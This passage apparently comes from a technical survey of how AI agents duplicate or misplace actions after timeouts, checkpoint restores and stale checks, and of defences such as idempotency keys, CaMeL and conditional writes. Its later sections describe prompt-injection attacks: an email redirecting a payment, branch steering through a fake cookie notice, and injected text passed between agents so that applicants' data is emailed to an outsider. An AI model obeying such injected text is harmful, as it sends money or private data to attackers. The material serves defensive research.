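The increase from 61% to 68% seems to come mainly from GPT-6 Sol. With the guard, the model received a message that the guard would check before any identical retry. Without the guard, Sol asked the operator in 12% of late-commit episodes and checked and retried in 59%. With the guard, it asked in 3% and checked and retried in 88%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Li attributes this to the promised check displacing the model's own, more cautious approach. The lesson for harness builders is to tell the model that an outcome is uncertain without suggesting that the harness can resolve it.

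*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a local record on its own. It ran two small Llama models on twelve business workflows in which a request took effect but the reply was lost. One harness retried after errors. Another kept a journal of its requests but could not check the services, so when an outcome was unclear it also retried, up to a limit. Duplicates occurred in 53% of trials without the journal and 52% with it.

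The journal made almost no difference because nothing in it stopped the retry, so this test doesn't show what happens when an agent treats a recorded action as done. A third harness attached keys to every request, but only three of the twelve workflows used services that recognised them, and the duplicate rate was still 45%. Sah and colleagues later tested two commercial models with services that all recognised keys, and found no duplicates in 960 trials.

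A key can stop the service from repeating a step, but it can't repair a half-finished operation. Sah and colleagues interrupted a multi-step operation partway through in four workflows. Simple retries, keys and the journal did not recover the operation in any trial. Checking first worked in 26% of trials, all in one workflow where the agent could see the finished part and had a permitted way to complete the rest.

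A stricter harness can avoid duplicates by refusing any action that might cause one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, gave a harness a list of everything that could have happened to each request, including possible delays. The harness blocked an action if it would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, under any possibility consistent with the evidence. No such violations occurred, but many tasks remained unfinished. Two models working under this restriction completed 9 of 58 tasks safely, or 30 of 58 when a planning program also suggested the next step.

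The list makes this possible because it sets the limit on delays that Proposition 1 requires. Zhu and colleagues stress that a local journal can't replace a guarantee that the service doesn't offer. For a real payment service, somebody would have to know how late a request could arrive.

### Checks inside the service

The ordering rule works more directly when the service itself holds and checks the record. In Xu's experiments, a simple runtime without keys resent requests when the reply was lost or late. This duplicated every new alert and every ticket update, but none of the 34 case status changes. Each status request included the status the case should have had beforehand, so the service rejected the second request because the first had already changed it.

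Sah and colleagues saw the same effect in a workflow that changed the structure of a database. The database didn't allow the same change twice, so blind retries caused no duplicates. A payment service could offer similar protection with a request such as "pay this invoice if it is unpaid", provided it checked and updated the invoice in one uninterrupted step. If the original request arrived after a retry had paid the invoice, the service would not pay it again. Fund is similar in that every withdrawal has to read the same entry.

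### Other tests of checking before retrying

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues are more positive about checking. They wrapped an agent's tools in code that checked the external state after an unclear result and retried only if the action hadn't taken effect. The agent used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and its two tasks were activating a customer's account, which included sending one welcome message, and recording an invoice.

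At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. It also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%. Each figure comes from 25 runs. The reduction in duplicates was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of task and fault level.

The comparison is biased towards the wrapper, because the ordinary agent was instructed to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. Li tested a similar wrapper on agents that were free to check, and found almost no benefit for the frontier models. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved from 59% to 62%. The two studies are consistent if the wrapper mainly makes agents check before retrying, which stronger models already do.

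Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tried a version that checked but never retried. Duplicates occurred in about 42% of runs with blind retries, 28% with checks before retries, and 20% with checks alone. Checks alone also had the highest success rate, about 80%. These figures come from a separate set of runs on one task, and the differences between the last two versions are small. Still, the results are consistent with Li's finding that a retry remains risky even after a careful check.

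Li describes two other projects that reported similar results. Sun (2026) tested five models on pairs of identical timeouts in 81 kinds of software task. In each pair, the action had taken effect in one case but not in the other. The models retried blindly about half the time when they had neither a stable key nor a way to look up the status. Li borrowed the idea of paired episodes from Sun, whose tests did not include delayed lookups or partly completed requests.

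*IdempotencyBench* (Gopnal Swamy, 2026) compared several retry methods and, like LIMBO, counted the real effects in a hidden ledger. The reported results are for scripted agents, which follow fixed rules instead of consulting a model. Gopnal Swamy concluded that exactly-once behaviour depends on the system that executes the actions, not on the prompt, and that keys help only if they stay the same across retries. Li's results with real models support the second conclusion. The first seems too strong for lost replies, where one sentence in the prompt had a clear effect, but it is well supported for late commits and redelivery.

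### Simulated services and real ones

LIMBO's percentages apply after a deliberate fault has occurred, so they don't show how often real payment requests time out or how many of the timed-out requests take effect late. Li modelled the services on documented conventions but chose the delay range of 40 seconds to 2 hours. A different range would change the results for waiting but not the proof.

The tasks were also fairly short, with about ten writes in the longest, and were of only twelve kinds. Li planned the main comparison in advance but added the tests of waiting, universal keys and the missing instruction later, so those tests are more exploratory.

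Results also depend on the form of the test. In one of Liu and colleagues' single-decision tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved all 128 times, which would cause no duplicates. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it caused duplicates after 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differed, but a model that declines to retry at one point may still retry later in a longer task.

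*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* offers some evidence about unplanned failures. In its recorded runs, agents wrote programs to operate simulated applications, mostly a shop, and some programs crashed because of their own errors. Across 13,988 runs, 1,897 crashes occurred after the program had already called for at least one change. After 71% of these crashes, the agent's next attempt called for the same changes again. Many of these repeats were harmless.

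Of 143 cases that the researchers could confirm and judge, 30 ended with lasting harm. Twenty of these involved duplicates. In the other ten, the agent deleted something it shouldn't have, such as the contents of a user's shopping cart, or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Checking a record of earlier actions for repeats would not have caught a wrong order, because the agent was placing it for the first time.

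## What happens when an agent is restored and writes the call again?

Many agent frameworks can return an agent to an earlier point in its task, which may erase the harness's record of a payment the supplier has already received. The harness would then not find that payment when it checks its record before paying again.

As the agent works, the framework saves checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state. It can later restore a checkpoint and continue from there, so a long task doesn't have to start over after a crash, and a user can undo a mistake or try a different approach.

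*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems with this feature and sorts them by what a checkpoint contains. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own data, such as the conversation and the progress of the task. Hermes and the coding agent Cline save project files. E2B, which provides isolated cloud computers for agents, saves the whole machine, including its memory and running programs. Restoring any of these checkpoints leaves the payment service's ledger unchanged.

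### A record that the restore erases

Suppose a harness saves a checkpoint, writes "paid" in the agent's state, and sends the supplier $500. Later in the task, an error makes the harness restore the checkpoint. This erases the "paid" entry but doesn't return the money, so the agent pays again. Writing the entry before the payment didn't prevent this, because the entry still came after the checkpoint.

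A contract that reverts also loses its early entry, but it gets the money back too. Write $s$ and $s'$ for the agent's state before and after the payment, and $W$ and $W'$ for the outside world before and after it. The payment is the change

$$(s, W) \to (s', W').$$

A revert returns everything to $(s, W)$. A restore produces $(s, W')$, a combination that never occurred in the original run.

The entry can survive if the harness keeps it outside the restored state or saves a new checkpoint after writing it. Wu and colleagues tested the second method. Their study seems to be the closest published comparison, in agents, of the contract rule's order with the reverse order. They built two versions of 96 small workflows, each with one outside action. One version acted before saving its progress, and the other saved first. They then caused a failure between the two steps and resumed from the latest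 checkpoint.

| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| All | 96 | 90 | 93 |

Acting first risks repeating the action, and recording first risks skipping it. The rates are high because every failure occurred between the two steps, so they don't show how often actions are repeated or skipped in practice. The record-first version marked the action as complete before taking it, as Fund does. The test didn't include an "about to pay" entry that would prompt the agent to investigate.

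### The same payment in different words

The service might recognise the second payment request as a repeat, even if the agent has forgotten the first. In the ACRFence paper, Zheng and colleagues point out that this protection relies on the two requests being identical, and that a restored agent's model may write the second one differently.

In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent creates a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank completes it. A service that Bob controls then returns a faulty response that crashes the agent, so the framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent sends the $500 again with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new transfer. Bob has now received $1,000, and both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records.

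Zheng and colleagues tried this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Qwen3-32B with a simulated bank. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 without one did. The test was small and used only one model. The reference was also a random label, and any program that generated a new one would probably produce a different label, so the result doesn't show how often a model changes the amount or the recipient. In Li's experiments, agents usually reused their keys, but the first key was still in the model's context.

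Rounding differences in the hardware can also change a model's output, even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to make the model always choose the most likely next word. *Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents*, a newsletter article for developers, cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave about 80 different answers.

Wu and colleagues measured this on a larger scale, in 1,735 task runs across five frameworks using DeepSeek-v4. They restored a random checkpoint from each run and continued from it three times. In 67.7% of runs, repeating produced a difference from the original that could affect the task's outcome. Differences arose particularly where the restored state left the next step open, for example by not specifying whether to inspect a file or change it first.

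Only 40 of the runs (2.3%) left an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of. Most of the tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments, so there were few chances to repeat something like a payment.

### Calls that the framework repeats

A framework can also repeat a call without new output from the model. Zheng and colleagues found at least 45 reports of problems with tools' side effects across 12 frameworks. CrewAI users reported emails going out twice, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that tools can run again when an agent resumes, and described the problem as architecturally difficult to fix. The reports cover different faults, including an undo feature in the code editor Cursor that reversed other agents' work. They don't establish how often these problems occur.

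In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks with fixed code in place of a model and counted side effects outside the framework. LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat completed steps after a planned interruption, such as a wait for approval. But after a crash, it repeated a completed step even when the step's result was already in its database. Khan killed the process after each of the five storage operations in a two-step task. At all four points before the task was complete, the restarted process repeated finished work.

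CrewAI also repeated completed steps after a restore, contrary to its documentation. The final total was correct because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the starting values. If the repeated step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice, but the program's state would have shown one charge.

The result was different when the restored state included the earlier action. Khan ran 80 trials with OpenAI's Agents SDK, 40 on each of two older OpenAI models. In each trial, an agent charged a customer once, and a new process then restored the saved conversation. The agent never charged again. (With 40 runs per model, the true rate for either could still be as high as 9%.)

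The documentation for two of these frameworks warns developers about side effects. LangChain explains that when LangGraph resumes after an interruption, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so any code before the interruption runs again. If one step pays a supplier and then asks a manager to check the receipt, the manager's reply triggers a second payment.

A developer can avoid this by putting the payment in a separate, earlier step. In the LangChain forum post *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, one developer asked whether this was the recommended method and complained that it "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime".

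Google warns that the rewind feature in its Agent Development Kit (ADK) restores a session's state and files but does not manage external dependencies. Rewound requests remain in the log, but the framework leaves them out of what it sends the model. After a rewind, the agent can therefore repeat a payment that is already in the log, unless the harness checks the log before paying.

Google's *DBOS plugin for ADK* describes an add-on that stores model and tool outputs in a database, and claims that agents can then recover from crashes without duplicating side effects. Like Temporal, though, the add-on can reuse a payment's result only if it stored that result before the crash.

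### Approvals that become usable again

Restoring an agent can also give it back a permission it has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe a manager who approves the deletion of one customer's data. The agent receives a single-use token, deletes the data, and is then restored to the point just after the approval. It has the token again and no memory of using it, so an employee could direct it to delete another customer's data.

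In the experiment, an approval service that checked only the token's signature accepted the token again in both attempts. A service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse. The list works because the service checks it every time and restoring the agent doesn't change it. But a service can lose its records when it is restored itself. A user of HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and other secrets, reported that a single-use token had reappeared after Vault's database was restored.

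Khan found that one approval in LangGraph could also trigger an action several times if several processes resumed the waiting agent at once. With 16 processes starting together, the action ran 16 times in each of the ten repetitions, on both databases tested. Across 400 runs with 2 to 16 processes, it ran 2,628 times instead of 400.

This happened because LangGraph recorded the approval as used only after the approved step had finished, so any process that arrived in the meantime found it unused. When Khan slowed the step, that period grew longer. The faulty Fund contract follows the same order, although its extra calls are nested instead of parallel.

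Khan's repair was to claim the approval in the shared database before the step runs. One process then went ahead and the others got an error, in all ten repetitions on each database. It also worked with two processes on different machines. This is very close to checks-effects-interactions, and it works because every process has to claim the same entry and only one can succeed. (If that process crashed after claiming the approval but before paying, the approval could be used up with the supplier still unpaid.)

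### Replay or a new branch

ACRFence is Zheng and colleagues' proposed remedy. It is a program between the agent and its tools that keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the state that a restore changes. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and looks for changes in matters such as the amount or recipient. There are three possible responses:

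- **The call repeats an earlier one.** ACRFence returns the stored result without contacting the bank.
- **The call is different.** ACRFence blocks it, shows the earlier log entry, and requires an explicit new branch before the agent can proceed.
- **The call reuses a spent approval.** ACRFence informs the agent before it makes the call.

The paper does not evaluate an implementation of ACRFence. It acknowledges that the comparing model could misclassify a call or be deceived by an attacker. If the model mistook a second, genuine $500 payment for a repeat, the agent would receive an old receipt and the supplier would go unpaid. The paper also doesn't specify whether ACRFence logs a call before or after making it, which matters if a crash occurs between the two steps.

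Khan proves that a request for a new branch needs an explicit marker. Suppose a framework receives the same answer to the same approval twice. The second answer may be an accidental repeat, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request for a second branch, which it should carry out. If nothing in the message distinguishes the two cases, the framework acts on either with the same probability $p$. Its chance of being wrong is $p$ for the accidental repeat and $1-p$ for the deliberate request. Since these add to 1, at least one is 50% or more.

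This also applies to ACRFence's comparing model, because comparing two identical requests cannot show which one the user meant as new. An ambiguous marker can cause errors, as it did in LangGraph. In 80 runs with two Claude models, Khan approved an action, then returned to the same approval and changed the decision. LangGraph used the first decision every time, and the tool ran again with the old value.

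A follow-up with the same lead author, *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026), replaces the model that does the comparing with a stricter record. Its example is an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase, and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to consider another supplier.

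The runtime keeps a record that the agent can't modify, so the approval and the payment are still on record after the restore. If the agent asks for approval again, the runtime reuses the existing one. It also rejects any plan that would pay both suppliers. As in the ordering rule, the runtime records its decision to allow a payment before it sends the request.

Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that a complete list of calls and approvals is not enough to decide how to handle the rewritten call. The runtime must also record which calls refer to the same action, because two otherwise identical records can require opposite decisions. They checked their main results in Lean and ran 19 tests of the program, but did not try it on agents using real services. Their method also requires every call to have a registered place in the task's workflow, which is difficult for an agent that chooses its steps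 as it goes.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a working system that restores an agent by replaying stored model and tool responses up to the checkpoint, much as Temporal does. Everything after the checkpoint runs live, so replay does not prevent the agent from repeating a payment it made after that point.

### What to base the idempotency key on

The harness could avoid comparing requests by giving the restored agent's payment the same idempotency key as the original. The restored agent may no longer have that key, so the harness must be able to recompute it. Published designs differ on what the key should be based on.

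Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the content of the request:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent}, \text{action type}, \text{payload}, \text{time bucket}).$$

A hash is a short code calculated from data, and even a tiny change normally produces a different code. The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the period in which the agent sends it. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, use only the request fields that each tool's description specifies. Their system has 85 business tools and, by default, returns the stored result for any repeat within 24 hours.

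Practitioners advise against building the idempotency key from anything the model writes. Tian Pan, in *Agent Idempotency Is an Orchestration Contract, Not a Tool Property*, warns that a model asked to retry a payment may round the amount differently or change one word of a memo. A key hashed from those arguments would then change, and the customer would pay twice. Pan would build the key from the run, the step, the tool and the business purpose, such as an order number. *Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents* gives similar advice and adds that the harness should raise an error if the same key arrives with different details.

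Neither approach covers every failure. The table shows what happens after a first $500 payment if the service recognises keys and the second request arrives within the time limit. In this example, the chosen fields are the supplier and the amount.

| Second request | Key from the full content | Key from chosen fields | Key from run, step and tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rewords a note to the supplier | Pays again | Doesn't pay again | Doesn't pay again, but should report the mismatch |
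| The model changes the amount | Pays again | Pays again | Doesn't pay again, but should report the mismatch |
| The restored agent makes the same request at a different step | Doesn't pay again | Doesn't pay again | Pays again |
| The agent owes the supplier another $500 and sends an identical request at a later step | Wrongly refuses | Wrongly refuses | Pays, correctly |

The third row is a particular problem for restored agents, which often take a different path. Pan proposes that a step mean a logical step, so two attempts to charge a customer count as one. But in a free-running loop, something still has to recognise that the two attempts have the same purpose.

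Including the invoice number in the key can help, because it identifies the debt however the model words the call or arrives at it. But if the key also includes the run, restarting the whole task produces a new key and possibly a second payment. A key based only on the invoice number would prevent that, but it would also block a second instalment on the same invoice unless the harness added something to distinguish the two payments.

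Sometimes a person wants to repeat an action. Pan would let a human operator authorise a new key but would not accept the model's statement that it is trying again. Otherwise, the harness would either return the stored result or tell the model that it has already made the call, depending on the tool's policy.

Pan recommends saving the key before making the call. For services that don't accept keys, the newsletter's sample code checks its own table of completed requests, makes the call, and only then adds the new entry. The article acknowledges that a crash between the call and the new entry can lead to a second call, and that two processes running at once can both pass the check.

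Finally, a checkpoint can outlast a key. Wu and colleagues report that LangGraph, Cline and E2B set no default time limit on checkpoints, but Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours. An agent restored from last week's checkpoint could therefore send the right key and still pay the supplier twice.

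## Does the order help when a tool's reply is hostile or the facts have changed?

An idempotency key can stop a service from making the same payment twice, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should pay at all. In a smart contract, fixed code determines that. The recipient of a withdrawal from Fund can call back or refuse the money, but it can't change the `withdraw` function. In an agent, the model instead chooses each action from text that includes the tools' replies.

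*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, explains why this is dangerous. A language model works by extending one long document, and nobody has a rigorous way to separate the instructions in it from the data. A harness can label a reply "for information only", but the model may still follow an instruction inside it. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no access to the agent. The attacker only needs to place text in an email, web page or invoice that the agent will read.

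Suppose the agent pays a supplier $500 for invoice 41, and the harness records the payment in the right order. The agent then opens an email containing an instruction to send $500 to a different account. If the model follows the instruction, the harness finds no earlier entry for that payment, so it writes "about to pay", sends the money and writes "paid". Each payment has happened exactly once and every entry is true, but the company has lost $500.

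The order protects Fund better than it protects the agent, because Fund's record of a person's share also limits how much that person can withdraw. The agent's entry for invoice 41 only prevents it from paying that invoice again.

A harness can also enforce limits. An opinion article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends using ordinary code to check each proposed action against fixed rules, regardless of why the model proposed it. In its example, a purchasing agent may pay only approved vendors, up to $50,000 per invoice, and needs a person's approval above $10,000. Such rules would stop the payment to the unknown account, but not an unwanted $500 payment to an approved vendor.

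### Planning before reading

Another approach is to order the agent's decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In plan-then-execute, one of the paper's six patterns, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the agent may then make only those calls.

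For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

The difference from an ordinary agent is easy to write down. Let $u$ be the user's request, $r_1, r_2, \dots$ the tools' replies and $M$ the model. An ordinary agent chooses its action at step $t$ from everything it has read so far:

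$$a_t = M(u, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

A plan-first agent uses the model once to produce a plan, $\pi = M(u)$, and then follows it:

$$a_t = \pi(r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

Under plan-then-execute, tool replies still supply values and may select among any branches in the plan, but they can't add actions to it. Checks-effects-interactions also puts the important work before contact with outsiders, but there the work is updating the contract's record rather than choosing actions.

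A plan can still cause harm if its tools are flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to only finding and moving files, but injected text could lead it to move sensitive files to a public network drive.

Some tasks can't be planned in advance because the result of one command determines the next. A database agent that follows the pattern can't look at its results and decide to run another query. The researchers expect little loss for email and calendar assistants, whose sequence of actions rarely needs to depend on what an email says.

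### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 at Google DeepMind, turns the plan into a computer program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. This model never sees untrusted data.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text, such as the amount and account number on an invoice.
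3. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, policies written as ordinary code inspect these labels and allow or refuse the call.

The fourth step is necessary because a fixed program can still act on false values. If the program pays whatever account the invoice names, injected text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. A policy that forbids payments to account numbers from untrusted sources would block the call. It would also block payment of a legitimate invoice from a new supplier, unless the account number came from a source the company trusts.

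Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without such policies. They adapted AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with simulated office, banking and travel tasks, by dividing its tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the benefit went to two older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. (They caution that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.)

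However, CaMeL also lowered the task success rate on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Other tests from 2026 found a larger drop in completed tasks or weaker protection. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo and recorded no successes in 629 attacks, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With SecureClaw's own defence, which keeps the usual agent loop, 4 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 59 tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, and the agent completed 27.5% of tasks. A filter called PromptArmor let 7.5% of attacks through, but the agent still completed 90% of tasks.

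In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), CaMeL on GPT-5.1 stopped only 54.8% of attacks, and task completion fell from 98.4% to 77.0%. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's design to agents that run shell commands and found no measurable reduction in attacks, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. A shell command can do almost anything, so a plan that permits one may rule out very little. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured delays with CaMeL that were ten to a hundred times those of an undefended agent.

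Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks to planning too early. Only after a reply arrived was it clear that the task needed another action, and by then the program could no longer change. They also had to document the format of every tool's replies, because the privileged model writes code to handle replies it will never see.

A payment that times out causes the same difficulty. The program must already contain a branch for it, such as one that checks the payment service and pays again if no payment appears. Li's experiments showed that this check can find no payment while the first one is still on its way.

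### Branches and handovers

Plans with many branches carry their own risk. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner can't see the screen, so it must prepare for everything that might appear there. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. A design like this can't handle tasks whose steps come from the untrusted material itself, such as a request to do whatever an email asks.

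Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated "branch steering", in which hostile content makes the program take a branch the attacker prefers. In their demonstration, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to another website. The program already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the attacker didn't have to add an action.

A payment program with a retry branch has the same weakness. If a tool falsely reports that the first payment failed, the program follows its plan and pays the supplier again. Marking the invoice as paid before the first call does help here, because the harness would then refuse the second call, but it would also refuse a retry after a real failure.

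Handing work from one agent to another can defeat the separation between instructions and data. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a coordinator passed work between them. Injected text in the database did not change the plans of the search agent or the coordinator, because both handled it as data. The coordinator then included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model treated the injected text as a trusted instruction and added an email sending the applicants' details to an outsider.

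They prove that this can happen in any such hierarchy of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, as long as users can ask for one tool's result to go into the next request. Their remedy is to split each request into instructions and data, and have the interpreter reject instructions that depend on a tool's output. With this change no attacks succeeded, but performance on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points. Version 1.1 of The DAO had a similar weakness because one function followed the ordering rule but its caller did not.

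CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, tests the order of a program's steps before any tool runs. It converts the program into a set of states and transitions, and a model checker (a program that examines every possible path) looks for violations of a stated rule. One of their rules is about disconnecting a possibly compromised computer from a network:

$$\mathbf{A}[\neg\,\text{isolate}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{confirm}].$$

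This means that on every path, the agent isolates the computer only after confirming which one it is. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the offending path, and the privileged model repairs the program. Britten and colleagues' system does something similar for contracts. Both proofs establish the order of the steps, but they can't show that what the agent confirmed is still true when it acts.

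### Facts that change after the check

The first stage of checks-effects-interactions tests conditions. Ethereum runs only one call at a time, so no other transaction can change those conditions before the update. An agent doesn't have this protection. It may check that an invoice is unpaid, spend several seconds choosing its next step, and pay the invoice just after a colleague has paid it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, which means that a condition stops being true after the program tests it but before the program relies on it.

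The gap can also be much longer. O'Reilly's article describes a 2025 case in which researchers at the security company Noma showed that text in a web form could make Salesforce's agent send customer data to an outside server. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses included that server's domain, but the domain's registration had lapsed, and the researchers had bought it for about $5.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, counted only two papers on agents acting on facts that changed after they checked them. One of the two, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten agents that operate web browsers. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but the page changes it to $700 before the agent clicks. Every agent failed in at least one of three categories: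 changes to the layout, changes to values such as prices, and codes that expire. Agents that select a button by its identity rather than its position on the screen often coped with layout changes, but this didn't help when the button stayed the same and the price changed.

The other is by Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*. They took AgentDojo's 97 tasks and removed those with fewer than two tool calls, leaving 66. After reading the correct sequence of calls for each, they judged that 56 were open to the fault, because one call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. They then tried three countermeasures on an agent running GPT-4o:

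- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the agent's calls** for risky pairs. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own sequences, and 14% in the sequences that the agent produced.
- **Fusing two calls into one tool**, so that the model no longer has to read the first result before the second call begins. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

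With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing the fault fell from 12% to 8%. This result is harder to interpret than the timing result because the evaluation doesn't explain why 12% is so far below the share of plans that were vulnerable (55 of 66).

Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tool as atomic, but 0.07 seconds is still a gap. If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of $\mu$ per second, the chance that at least one falls within a gap of $g$ seconds is

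$$1 - e^{-\mu g}.$$

With one change a minute, fusing the calls reduces the chance of a change between the check and the action from about 2.8% to 0.12%. The formula no longer applies if somebody can choose when the change happens. An atomic operation prevents any change between the check and the action, regardless of timing.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) used a PostgreSQL database to compare several ways of checking that an operation was still safe. They tested sixteen kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting somebody a role. With a separate check immediately before the write, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe when changes arrived at random times. When the researchers placed a change exactly between the check and the write, 45.5% were unsafe, the same as with no check at all.

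Neither test produced unsafe results with a conditional write, in which the database checks the condition and makes the change in a single step. Jiang and colleagues couldn't offer browser agents an equivalent, because a web page keeps running while the agent decides. Their defence monitors the page and cancels the click if it detects a change, but this still leaves a gap of around a tenth of a second.

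Even an atomic check covers only the conditions written into it. Zheng, Long and colleagues added five hazards their conditions didn't cover, including a file that another job had just started using, and the conditional write prevented none of them. When a separate system checked the agent's permission first, 9.1% of writes were unsafe, because permission could end between the check and the write.

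A simpler guard blocks a write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. This was safe under the declared conditions, but it blocked the write after 80% of harmless changes, such as an update to an audit field. No unsafe writes occurred when the harness stored the version number, but 4.9% of writes were unsafe when the model had to repeat it. This was mainly because one of the three small models often gave a different number from the one it had read.

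The harness's message after a refusal affects whether the model retries. In cases where retrying was never safe, models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6% when the message gave the current facts and named the condition that had failed.

### A genuine reply in the wrong task

A tool's reply can be accurate and free of hidden instructions but belong to a different task. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that should cancel order 2941. The harness mistakenly delivers a status report about order 1837 from an earlier task, and the agent cancels order 1837.

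Faults of this kind have occurred in real software. Zhi and colleagues cite a report that LangGraph's JavaScript version mixed up data from separate conversations, and a vulnerability in an MCP software kit that could send one client's response to another. Their benchmark, ReplayBench, deliberately causes the mix-up by saving a real result from one task and delivering it unchanged to another through a recovery log, a queue or a cache. It then checks whether the simulated service ends up in the wrong state. Its rates therefore measure how agents behave after a mix-up, not how often mix-ups happen.

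The main test covered eight models, three agent frameworks and seven kinds of work, including email, banking and file sharing, with ten trials of each combination. On average, 64.9% of trials ended in the wrong state. The model made most of the difference, with averages from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The three frameworks' averages were all between 61% and 69%. (Zhi and colleagues also report 98.9% across all 19 kinds of work and four kinds of error, but that figure is for GPT-5.5 in a single framework.)

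The other three kinds of error involve the right object at the wrong time. The result is out of date, comes from an action the agent has already completed, or arrives before an earlier step is finished. Zhi and colleagues tested all eight models on these errors in file sharing. When the result came from a completed action, 21 of the 24 combinations of model and framework repeated the action in every trial. Qwen3.8-Max never shared the wrong file in the main test, but it failed every time on these three kinds of error.

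A model that resisted prompt injection could still act on misplaced results. In a comparison using email and file sharing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ignored every injected instruction but acted on every misplaced result. Warnings helped more when they were explicit. In file sharing, GPT-5.5 always acted on an old approval after the file's state had changed, but only 20% of the time when the text also said somebody had revoked it.

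Checks written in ordinary code did better than warnings. Zhi and colleagues tried three with GPT-5.5 on email and file sharing. The first accepts a result only if it matches the call the agent is waiting for. The second gives each result a single-use ticket, which the agent needs in order to change anything. The third rejects an action if the object has changed since the tool produced the result. Each check eliminated the errors without blocking any legitimate action.

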